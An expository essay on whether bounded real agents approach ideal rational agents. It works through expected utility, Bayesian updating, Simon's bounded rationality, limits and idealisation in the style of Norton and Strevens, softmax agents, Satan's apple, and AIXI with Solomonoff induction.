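# Ideal rational agents and bounded real agents: whether the ideal is the limit of the series

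## What ideal agents and bounded agents are

In decision theory, an ideal agent is perfectly rational. It always picks the option with the best expected result, revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and knows every logical consequence of what it believes, with no limit on how much it can compute. A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power. People, animals, companies and computers are all bounded agents. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proved many results about ideal agents, but they disagree about how far those results hold for bounded ones. They also disagree about whether bounded agents come to resemble ideal agents as they improve, or whether an ideal agent is a different kind of thing.

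### Preference, utility and credence

An agent prefers one thing to another if it ranks the first higher when it has to choose. A utility is a number that records such a ranking: the more the agent prefers an outcome, the higher the outcome's utility. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the act will lead to it:

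EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella when her credence in rain is 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

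Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. Suppose instead that the walker minds the rain less, and her utilities are 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Her choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. It does not depend on the zero point or the unit, because doubling every utility or adding 7 to each leaves every choice the same.

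Decision theorists disagree about what "given A" means in this definition. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take an open box holding $1,000. Evidential decision theorists count the agent's own choice as evidence about the prediction, so on their definition taking only the closed box has the higher expected utility. Causal decision theorists hold that the choice cannot change what is already in the box, so on their definition taking both boxes has the higher expected utility. The two definitions agree in ordinary cases such as the umbrella, but they describe different ideal agents, and anyone who claims that real agents approach the ideal has to say which one they mean.

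### The axioms behind expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument for this rule in 1944. They considered preferences between gambles, meaning lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed a few conditions on them. In the version on LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* page there are four:

- Completeness. Of any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds them impossible to compare.
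- Transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity. If the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Nothing is infinitely better than anything else.
- Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A (and C otherwise) to a 30% chance of B (and C otherwise), and likewise for any other chance above zero and any C.

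Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

The umbrella example shows how the construction works. The best outcome (dry and free) has the value 1 and the worst (wet) has the value 0. By continuity, the walker finds some gamble between these two outcomes as good as being dry but encumbered. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the utility of being dry but encumbered, which is one half with the first set of numbers and one third with the second. By independence, she can replace any outcome inside a gamble with its equivalent chance of the best outcome, so every gamble reduces to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the weighted average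 in the formula. Leaving the umbrella gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, which is less than one half but more than one third, so she takes the umbrella with the first set of numbers and leaves it with the second.

The result does not require the agent to do any of this arithmetic. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* says that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise. The axioms also do not restrict what an agent may want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry calls the theory a minimal account of rationality, one that concerns how attitudes fit together and not which values are reasonable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents who have only their own credences to go on.

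Theorists also dispute the axioms, and the dispute most relevant here is over completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, completeness is "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", and economists and philosophers since Robert Aumann in 1962 have developed theories of agents who can neither prefer one option to another nor be indifferent between them. Other theorists drop independence, often because people's actual choices violate it. One defence of the axioms is that an agent who violates them can be caught in a money pump, a sequence of trades that is certain to leave the agent worse off, but theorists disagree about how much this defence establishes.

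### The ideal Bayesian and logical omniscience

Maximizing expected utility is a rule for choice, but describing an ideal agent over time also requires a rule for learning. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a credence in every possibility (its prior) and updates these credences by Bayes' rule after each observation. The new credence in a hypothesis is the old one multiplied by the probability of the observation given the hypothesis and divided by the overall probability of the observation. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility.

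Suppose the walker sees a clear sky at dawn, and that clear dawns come before a quarter of rainy days and three quarters of dry ones. Her credence in rain falls from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75), which is one third. On the first set of utilities, leaving the umbrella is now worth about 6.7 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it at home.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), pictures an agent's prior probability as sand spread over a sheet of paper on which each area is a possible world. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent sweeps the sand off those areas and spreads it over the ones that remain, so the total never changes. Nobody can build such an agent, but according to the *Superintelligence Reading Group*'s summary of the passage, it is a useful standard for judging imperfect agents. Bostrom goes further and describes AI research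 as a search for "ways of tractably approximating the Bayesian ideal". But one can grade agents by their distance from an ideal without supposing that any of them is approaching it.

Real agents can't be ideal Bayesians, mostly because an ideal Bayesian is logically omniscient, which means that it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. This follows from the probability axioms. If A entails B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A, and every logical truth must have credence 1. An ideal Bayesian is therefore certain of every theorem, even if it knows little about the weather.

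Savage recognized that to comply fully with his own theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking without paradox, and suspected that it could not.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave an idea of the scale. Take 140 logically independent beliefs and check them for consistency by brute force, going through every combination of true and false. There are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.4 × 10⁴², and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* entry puts the time for an ultra-fast supercomputer at 20 billion years. (The entry calls these pairs of beliefs, which is a slip: 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.)

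### Simon and bounded rationality

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) set out to replace the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows his options, has a stable ranking of results and can calculate which option is best. Simon pointed out that such an agent must attach a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes completely, and know either what each act will lead to or the probability of each result. He found no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He wanted to describe a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" in the environments where they live. The name "bounded rationality" followed in 1957.

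Simon's example of a house sale compares the two kinds of agent. Offers arrive day by day, and the seller must set a lowest acceptable price each morning. The ideal seller sets the price that maximises her expected receipts. On any day, this price equals what she can expect to get if the house does not sell that day and she sets all later prices optimally. She can work it out backwards from the last day if she knows the probability distribution of offers for every day to come. The bounded seller, who does not know these distributions, starts with a high price, adjusts it up or down in response to the offers she receives, and takes the first offer at or above it, without calculating any probabilities.

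Simon used chess to estimate how much search this avoids. Sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ lines of play. In the two positions he tried, a player could examine fewer than 100 lines by looking only for a move that leads to a clearly won position and dropping any move that a reply refutes.

Simon considered keeping the maximiser but counting the time and effort of search against its pay-offs. He rejected this as a general account because the agent usually does not know how much time and effort further search would take or what it would bring. He was less clear about how bounded agents relate to the ideal. He called human rationality an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the global kind, which seems to place it on a scale that ends at the ideal. Yet he also separated the question of how an agent should behave given its limits from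 that of how to raise those limits, and he thought the first could be studied on its own.

### Superintelligent is not the same as ideal

The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. This definition compares the machine with people, whereas an ideal agent meets a fixed standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky's encyclopedia page *Superintelligent*, last updated in 2016, distinguishes "optimal" performance, which nothing could improve on, from "strongly superhuman" performance, which is much better than any human's. For example, a small program can play perfect tic-tac-toe, though nobody would call it superintelligent. Chess engines beat every human but still do not play perfect chess.

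Yudkowsky also writes on his page that superintelligences "are still bounded", given anything like known physics. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001) that the whole universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. If Cherniak's example had 400 independent beliefs instead of 140, there would be about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ combinations of true and false, and a computer made of the whole universe could not have checked them all by now. Cleverer methods settle many such cases quickly, but no known method is fast for all of them. No physical agent can be logically omniscient, however good its design.

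*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes a different kind of limit. In chaotic systems, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so after about ten days a weather simulation does worse than a guess from historical climate records, and better measurements extend the useful forecast only slightly. This restricts what a superintelligence could do, but it doesn't distinguish bounded agents from ideal ones, because an ideal Bayesian with the same imprecise measurements would also be unsure of the weather.

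A superintelligence with these limits could still be powerful. Yudkowsky compares it to a supernova, which is extremely hot but not infinitely hot. He claims that a superintelligence would be "efficient" relative to humans, meaning that no person could predict the direction of its errors or think of a plan that served its goals better than its own. An agent could be efficient in this sense and still violate the axioms in ways that no human could spot or exploit.

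### Three questions that often run together

People who say that real agents approach the ideal may have any of three claims in mind.

The mathematical question is whether a series of bounded agents converges on the ideal agent. A series here means agents ordered by one stated quantity, such as computing time, noise or model size. The answer can depend on how one measures distance from the ideal. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* mentions programs that judge whether other programs will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no such program can be right about every case, but if "I don't know" is an allowed answer, programmers can keep writing better ones. Each new program settles cases that the last could not, so the series improves without end by that measure. But it gets no closer to perfection when measured by the number of cases left open, because every program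 still answers "I don't know" infinitely often.

Another question, a normative one, is whether an agent is better for being nearer the ideal. Defenders of ideal agents compare them with the frictionless surfaces of introductory physics. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their view, no one can check all their beliefs for consistency, but an adult who checks more of them is more rational than a child who checks few. A good reply in the same entry is that physicists later put friction back in and regard the fuller model as better, whereas many philosophers treat the ideal as the final word. Savage's bettor is a harder case still, because computing the digit of π brings him closer to the ideal but loses him money.

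The blog series *Inquiry under bounds* traces the disagreement to what the philosopher Edward Stein called the Standard Picture, the view that rationality is only consistency and coherence. Its requirements are the same for every agent, including young children and animals. The series argues that when people fall short of these requirements, the fault sometimes lies with the theory rather than the person. Computer scientists have proposed another standard, bounded optimality, which an agent meets if it runs the best program for its machine.

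The last claim is a prediction that real systems move towards the ideal as they improve. Only observation can settle whether this is true, and the answer may vary between kinds of system. The prediction is easy to accept for anyone who holds what the AI researcher Richard Ngo has called "realism about rationality", roughly the view that intelligence has a simple and general theory.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Expected utility theory predicts people's choices badly in many situations, but this does not show whether people ought to follow it. A proof that agents converge as their computing time grows need not apply to systems that engineers improve in some other way, such as with more training data. An agent can also move steadily towards the ideal without converging to it. Suppose each doubling of an agent's computing time halves the gap between its error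 rate and 10%, so that the rate falls from 20% to 15% to 12.5%. Each measured rate would be lower than the last, but none would fall below 10%.

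## When a series of agents approaches an ideal agent and when it does not

Even if the error rate in a series of agents falls towards zero, there may be no error-free agent at the limit of the series. If there is one, some of what is true of it may not be even nearly true of the later agents in the series. Philosophers of physics have studied the same problem, because physicists often treat a gas or a crystal with very many particles as if it had infinitely many.

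### Limit properties and limit systems

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealisation is another system, real or imaginary, whose properties serve as an inexact description of the first. For a stone that has just begun to fall through thin air, the statement that its speed equals gravitational acceleration times the elapsed time is an approximation. A stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation, because the statement is exactly true of it.

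An idealisation becomes an approximation if we keep the description and discard the idealised system. Turning an approximation into an idealisation can fail when the idealised system is supposed to lie at the end of an infinite series. Norton shows this by tracking the ratio of surface area to volume in three solids that grow from a sphere of radius 1.

| Series | Ratio of area to volume | Limit of the ratio | Solid at the end of the series | Its ratio |
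|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule: a cylinder of length a with round caps | (2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3) | 2 | infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Sphere of growing radius r | 3/r | 0 | none | none |
| Ellipsoid, stretched in one direction only | close to 3π/4 when long | 3π/4, about 2.36 | infinite cylinder | 2 |

As the capsule gets longer, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches that of an infinite cylinder, which is exactly 2. The ratio is 2.57 at length 1, 2.12 at length 10 and 2.01 at length 100. The growing sphere's ratio also has a limit, but no solid corresponds to it, because an infinitely large sphere would have to consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and no such points exist. The ellipsoid is the most misleading case, because a very long one looks just like a cylinder around its middle. But it tapers over its whole length, however long it gets, and the thinner parts have more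 surface for their volume. Its ratio therefore approaches 2.36 rather than the infinite cylinder's 2.

Norton calls the value that a property approaches the "limit property", and the thing at the end of the series, if there is one, the "limit system". He thinks limit systems are never worth the risk in cases like these, because a limit system that has the limit property adds nothing beyond that property, and one that lacks it is misleading.

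Norton writes about physical systems, but his distinction also applies to agents. Agents replace the solids, a parameter such as computing time replaces length, and a property such as expected utility replaces the ratio. All three outcomes occur for agents too.

### An agent that approaches the ideal

The best-behaved example comes from Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. Their agent starts with default probabilities p₀ of picking each option. Thinking changes these to new probabilities p, and the further p moves from p₀, the more the thinking costs. The agent chooses p to maximise

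Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p has moved from p₀, which is zero if the agent sticks to its defaults. The parameter β sets how cheap thinking is. The best p for this agent is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x))

which is a version of what AI researchers call the softmax rule. At β = 0 the agent follows its defaults, and as β grows it concentrates on the best option. Suppose that it has two options, with utilities 10 and 9, and even defaults.

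| β | Probability of picking the better option | Expected loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

At β = 1, the agent could choose the better option with certainty, but the thinking required would subtract log 2, or 0.69, leaving a net value of 9.31. Not thinking at all would leave 9.5. The agent does best by choosing the better option with probability 0.731, which leaves a net value of 9.62.

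The expected loss also has an upper bound that does not depend on the utilities. If the two options differ in utility by d, the agent picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βd)), so its expected loss is d/(1 + exp(βd)). This is low when d is small, because little is at stake, and when d is large, because the agent rarely picks the worse option. The expected loss is greatest when βd is about 1.28, where it is about 0.28/β. An agent with β = 10 therefore never loses more than about 0.028 on average.

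The agent's choices approach the ideal less reliably than its losses do. Between options worth 10 and 9.99, the agent with β = 10 picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. Raising β makes the agent more likely to pick the better option here, but for every β there are options so close in value that the choice is still almost even. An expected-utility maximiser is therefore a good guide to how much such an agent will get, but not to which of two nearly equal options it will pick.

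The agent can lose more when it has more options. It could always put all its probability on the best option, with a thinking penalty of log(1/p₀)/β, where p₀ is the default probability of that option. Since it chooses the probabilities that give the best result after subtracting the penalty, its expected loss cannot exceed this amount. For a million options with equal defaults, the limit is 13.8/β. The agent approaches the ideal only if p₀ is above zero, because it never picks an option with zero default probability, however small the penalty for thinking becomes.

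Ortega and Braun also relate β to the number of options an agent draws. They consider an agent that draws options at random and keeps the best one so far. They prove that its choice probabilities differ from those of the softmax rule, with β set to the number of draws, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as that number grows. In their example, an agent draws numbers from 1 to 10, and 0.02 is subtracted from its result for each draw. Its expected net result peaks at about 35 draws. More draws would bring it closer to the agent that always finds a 10, but would lower its expected net result.

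Even in this model, the limit depends on which steps β applies to. Ortega and Braun allow a separate β for each step of a decision, including steps where chance determines what happens. The value of a gamble is then (1/β) log Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)). In the umbrella example, with the walker's first set of utilities, taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the value of β. The value of leaving it at home tends to its expected utility of 4 as β for the weather goes to zero, to the best outcome of 10 as β goes to infinity, and to the worst outcome of 0 as β goes to minus infinity. The walker therefore approaches an expected-utility maximiser only if β goes to infinity for her choices and to zero for the weather. If a single β governs both and goes to infinity, the limit agent is an extreme optimist who never takes the umbrella.

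### When there is no agent at the end

Suppose an agent may name any number below 1 and receives that amount. One agent names 0.9, the next 0.99, the next 0.999, and so on. Their payments tend to 1, but there is no ideal agent for the series to approach. An agent that named 1 would break the rule, and for every allowed number there is a higher one that is also allowed.

In this case, an agent that always picks the best option cannot exist even in theory, because there is no best option. More computing power would not change that. The agent's preferences can still satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because the axioms do not guarantee that every set of options contains a best one. AIXI is different because it is at least a well-defined ideal, even though nobody can program it.

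Two limit properties of this series cannot belong to the same agent. Every agent names a permitted number, and the payments tend to 1, but no agent can name a permitted number and receive 1. *Infinite Idealizations* (Norton 2012) argues that textbook accounts of heat wrongly assign such incompatible properties to a single process. In Norton's example, two bodies exchange 100 units of heat in a series of ever slower processes. Across the series, the temperature difference between the bodies falls from 1 degree to 0.0001, and the entropy created falls from 1.11 to 0.0001. In the limit, the temperature difference and the entropy created are both zero, and the heat exchanged is still 100 units. But no process has all of these properties, because bodies at the same temperature exchange no heat, however long they have.

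The missing ideal matters less when utility has an upper bound. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God offers to let you live for any finite time you choose. If the utility of a longer life rises towards an upper bound, they can at least advise you to choose a very long life, which will bring you close to that bound. The same approach works for the number game, where an agent that names 0.999999 gives up less than a millionth. If utility rises without bound, no choice is close to the best, and they suggest only ranking the choices, without asking which one it is rational to make.

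### When the agent at the end does worse

The puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's apple is the counterpart of the ellipsoid. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. She has to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many, but not if she takes finitely many. Above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and after that to have as much apple as possible.

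Suppose, for example, that the Garden is worth 10 to Eve and the whole apple 1, and that piece 1 is half of the apple, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth and so on. In a series of agents, the first takes only piece 1, the second takes pieces 1 and 2, and the nth takes the first n pieces. Their utilities are 10.5, 10.75, 10.875 and so on, which tend to 11. The nth agent and all later ones take piece n, so the series approaches, piece by piece, an agent that takes every piece. That agent eats the whole apple but loses the Garden, so its utility is 1. The paper *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* gives a general account of such cases, in which a sequence of choices converges to a "limit choice" that is worth much less than the limit of their utilities.

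Satan argues that a rational Eve should take every piece. She is better off taking piece 1, whatever she does about the other pieces. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple without penalty, and if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same holds for every other piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this argument fails if Eve makes one decision about all the pieces. It would work if she had finitely many options. Suppose someone's green trousers go better than their other trousers with every combination of shirt and shoes. They should wear an outfit with green trousers, because one of the finitely many outfits must be best, and it must include green trousers. But Eve has no best option, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece.

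They accept Satan's conclusion in one version of the story. In this version, Eve decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. She cannot bind herself to a plan, and she is sure that what she does now will not affect what she does later. They argue that she ought to take each piece, although she will lose the Garden. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so the best he can do for Eve is to tell her to take piece 37. On their view, Eve reasons perfectly and suffers only because she cannot bind herself.

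This defence assumes causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist could refuse piece 37 because similar advisers will probably refuse theirs too. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also rejects the defence. He argues that if a decision rule were never at fault for disasters that befall only agents who cannot bind themselves, surprising consequences would follow in other debates about decision rules. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that these agents can be money-pumped, even though their preferences show no obvious defect.

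If Arntzenius and colleagues are right, a bounded Eve does better than an ideal one. An Eve who has time for only n decisions and follows the same rule as the ideal Eve takes n pieces and keeps the Garden. Each extra decision makes her slightly better off, but an Eve with no limit on her decisions loses almost everything.

The relation reverses if the agents differ in noise rather than in time. An ideal Eve resolves to stop after a million pieces and does so. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that if Eve instead has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many and lose the Garden. The same happens for any fixed chance above zero, so reducing the noise without eliminating it does not bring her outcome any closer to the ideal Eve's.

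No physical agent will make infinitely many decisions, so none will face this outcome. The puzzle shows that limits can mislead us about agents, but it does not show that they often do.

### Several agents at once

The limit of a series of bounded agents can also differ from the ideal in games with only two players and two options. Game theorists usually describe ideal players by a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced a version for imperfect players, the quantal response equilibrium. In its usual form, each player's probabilities follow from the other's by the softmax rule with even defaults. Ortega and Braun note that this form is therefore a special case of their own model.

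Any limit of these equilibria as β grows is a Nash equilibrium. If one option remained worse than another by a fixed amount, the softmax rule would push its probability to zero, so in the limit no player uses an option when a better one is available. But not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit. Suppose two players choose between A and B without seeing each other's choice, and each gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium. Both choosing B is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to A alone still gets 0, but it is not a limit of these equilibria.

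A softmax player's expected payoff from A is the probability that the other player chooses A, and the payoff from B is zero. Each player therefore chooses A at least half the time, whatever β is. This makes the other player's expected payoff from A at least a half, so each chooses A with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(−β/2)), which tends to 1 as β increases. Both players choose A with probability 0.66 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 5. No series of these players approaches the equilibrium in which both choose B.

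A is never worse than B and might be better if the other player makes a mistake. This is a good reason to reject the equilibrium and to argue that ideal players would not choose B either, but it appeals to imperfect players to decide what perfect ones should do.

Agents may also get close to the limit only when β is very high. If both players have a default probability of one in a thousand for A, they can remain in an equilibrium near B until β passes about 370. A lone agent with the same default, choosing between options that differ by 1, picks the better one more than 99.9% of the time at β = 15. Interaction can also keep nearly ideal players from approaching ideal behavior at all. In the email game, players just short of common knowledge act quite differently from players who have it.

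### Choosing the parameter, the property and the measure

We can therefore say whether real agents approach the ideal only after naming a parameter and a property. Nguyen and Frigg (2020) make the corresponding demand of models in physics in *Unlocking Limits*. One of their examples is a staircase that rises by 1 over a horizontal distance of 1. A carpet for it must be 2 long, however many steps there are. As the steps get smaller, the staircase gets arbitrarily close to a straight slope, whose length is √2, or about 1.41. The slope is therefore a good model of the stairs' position but not of their length.

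Whether the ideal agent differs in kind from the agents in the series can depend on which property is compared. At every finite β, the softmax agent does not always pick the better option, but its limit agent does, so by this property the two differ in kind. The difference in their expected loss, however, shrinks to zero as β grows. Nguyen and Frigg describe a parallel dispute about magnets. Robert Batterman concludes that infinite magnets are different from finite ones because only an infinite magnet can have a mathematically sharp transition. Jeremy Butterfield focuses on the magnetisation, which gets closer to that of an infinite magnet as finite magnets get larger.

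Strevens's *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* defends the limit systems that Norton distrusts, using an example from population genetics. A population contains organisms of types A and B, and chance makes the share of A in the next generation uncertain. The larger the population, the more closely this share clusters around its expected value of, say, 60%. Biologists say that the share would be exactly 60% in an infinite population, but an infinite population has no such share. If it contains infinitely many of each type, listing them alternately suggests a share of one half, while listing two As for every B suggests two thirds.

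Norton would call the biologists' exact model a mere aid to calculation. Strevens objects that biologists use it to explain real evolutionary changes. He argues that this is legitimate because the finite populations are enough to determine the model. Their probability distributions converge on a definite distribution, so nobody needs to describe an infinite population. The softmax agent fits his account well. One cannot put β = ∞ into the formula, but as β grows the choice probabilities still converge on those of a definite agent.

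Strevens adds that one must first choose a measure of similarity, and for agents this choice is the hard part. If one compares agents piece by piece, the agents in Satan's apple approach the agent that takes every piece. If one counts the pieces on which two agents differ, they never get closer to that agent, because each of them refuses infinitely many pieces. Strevens recommends a measure under which the thing to be explained also converges, which would rule out the piece-by-piece comparison if the thing to be explained is Eve's utility. But then one must know how utility behaves along the series before choosing the measure, so one cannot learn this from the limit agent.

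Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that an idealised model can be justified by comparing it with a somewhat more realistic one, which is a weaker requirement than convergence. Some philosophers hold that the only way to justify such a model is to work back from it to a complete and accurate description of the world, but Luo and Chua reply that nobody ever has such a description. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. Van der Waals's equation includes both and shows that the simpler law works well at low pressure and high temperature, although the equation is itself idealised. Similarly, the expected-utility maximiser can be compared with the softmax agent, which is more realistic because thinking uses up its resources, but is still idealised because it knows the exact utility of every option.

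How close a model has to be depends on its purpose. Luo and Chua point out that a stick figure can show how a person walks but not their facial expression. They also accept that some limits break down. Flat spacetime, for example, is not a well-behaved limit of curved spacetimes, because the energy jumps. In such cases they would look for the same feature in models that other researchers have built by different methods, or check whether the model's predictions get closer to measurements as researchers refine it. Checking predictions against measurements suits agents for which nobody has a formula with a parameter to vary. It can justify using an ideal agent to predict certain choices within a known margin of error, even if no series of real agents converges on it.

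## Uncomputable agents and their computable approximations

The best-known ideal agent in AI research is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It starts with very weak assumptions about its environment, learns more using a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and plans ahead with what it has learned. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so it is an open question what it could mean for real programs to approach AIXI.

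### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit in a string of 0s and 1s. It uses a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Imagine feeding this machine a program whose bits come from coin flips. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, except those that only add bits to the end of another such program. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up and a 20-bit program about 1 in a million, so short programs contribute most to the sum. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. This is Bayesian updating with programs as the hypotheses and a prior that favours simple ones.

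The method makes few errors in total. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence. That program alone adds 2^(−100) to the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−100), however much of the sequence has appeared. But M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit. Each time the predictor predicts the wrong bit, it gives the right one a probability of one half or less, and the product at least halves. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 errors, even if the sequence never ends.

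A similar result holds when the source is random. If someone who knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E, as Leike and Hutter report in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).

The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translating program of fixed length. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, the limit in the example rises from 100 errors to 1,100, but it is still fixed.

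### From prediction to action

AIXI receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that take in actions and return observations and rewards, and again the shorter ones have more weight. Let ξ be the weighted mixture of all these environments, a an action, e what the agent receives after it, and r the reward. If the agent has a lifetime of m steps, its choice at step t is the action that attains the maximum in

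max over a_t, Σ over e_t, …, max over a_m, Σ over e_m of (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_1 … e_m, given a_1 … a_m)

AIXI works out which action is best by reasoning backwards from the last step, as Simon's ideal seller does with house prices. When the future is unlimited, Hutter gives later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite.

Planning ahead can give an agent a reason to experiment. Suppose it has two levers. Lever 1 always pays 0.5. Lever 2 always pays 1 in environment A and nothing in environment B. A's program is 12 bits long and B's is 10, so B starts with four times the weight of A, or 0.8 against 0.2. With one pull left, lever 2 has an expected reward of 0.2, so the agent pulls lever 1. With ten pulls left, it can try lever 2 once and then stay with whichever lever is better. This plan has an expected total reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 9 = 5.6, against 5 for pulling lever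 1 every time, so the agent tries lever 2. AIXI makes the same kind of calculation over infinitely many environments.

Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions become accurate in any computable environment. But AIXI may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### Why no program learns every computable sequence

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn everything that Solomonoff's predictor learns. For any program P that computes a probability for the next bit given the earlier bits, we can construct a sequence that P never learns. Each bit is 0 if P gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise, so P never gives the right bit a probability above one half. The sequence is still computable, because a short routine that runs P can generate it. Solomonoff's predictor therefore learns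 it after at most as many errors as there are bits in P and the routine together.

Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. He thought scientists escape the problem because they accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and so reach any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that this only moves the difficulty to whoever proposes the hypotheses, because no program can list exactly the computable ones. A Bayesian could also rely on someone else to propose hypotheses. For any computable sequence, there is a computable Bayesian predictor that learns it because the sequence is among its hypotheses, but no single computable predictor learns all computable sequences.

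One can arrange these predictors in a series by listing all computable sequences and letting the nth predictor be a Bayesian whose hypotheses are the first n. Each computable sequence appears somewhere in the list, and every predictor from that point on can learn it. But every predictor also fails on infinitely many sequences further down the list. The limit agent, whose hypotheses are the whole list, learns every computable sequence, which no agent in the series does. For any single sequence, though, the later predictors already do what the limit agent does. As with the magnets in the dispute between Batterman and Butterfield, whether the limit differs in kind depends on which property one considers.

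Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument because it is not computable. A program can approach M(x) from below by running ever more programs for ever longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x, but it can never compute how much weight remains to be added. Predictions are even harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such sums, and the estimated ratio can rise or fall as both sums grow.

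Sterkenburg argues that these ratios undermine the claim that Solomonoff's predictor is the best possible learner. The claim compares it with predictors whose probabilities for whole strings a program can approximate from below. Its total loss exceeds that of any such rival by at most a fixed amount. But a program can approximate its own predictions only through estimates that move both up and down. If such a predictor counts as a learner, so does every other predictor of that type, and for each of them Putnam's construction gives a sequence at the same level of difficulty that it never learns. Moving to still harder predictors does not help, because the construction works at every level. Solomonoff's predictor therefore learns everything that any computable predictor learns, but it is not the best of its own type. Someone who believes that all regularities in nature are computable could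 accept this, though Sterkenburg thinks that such a belief needs its own defence.

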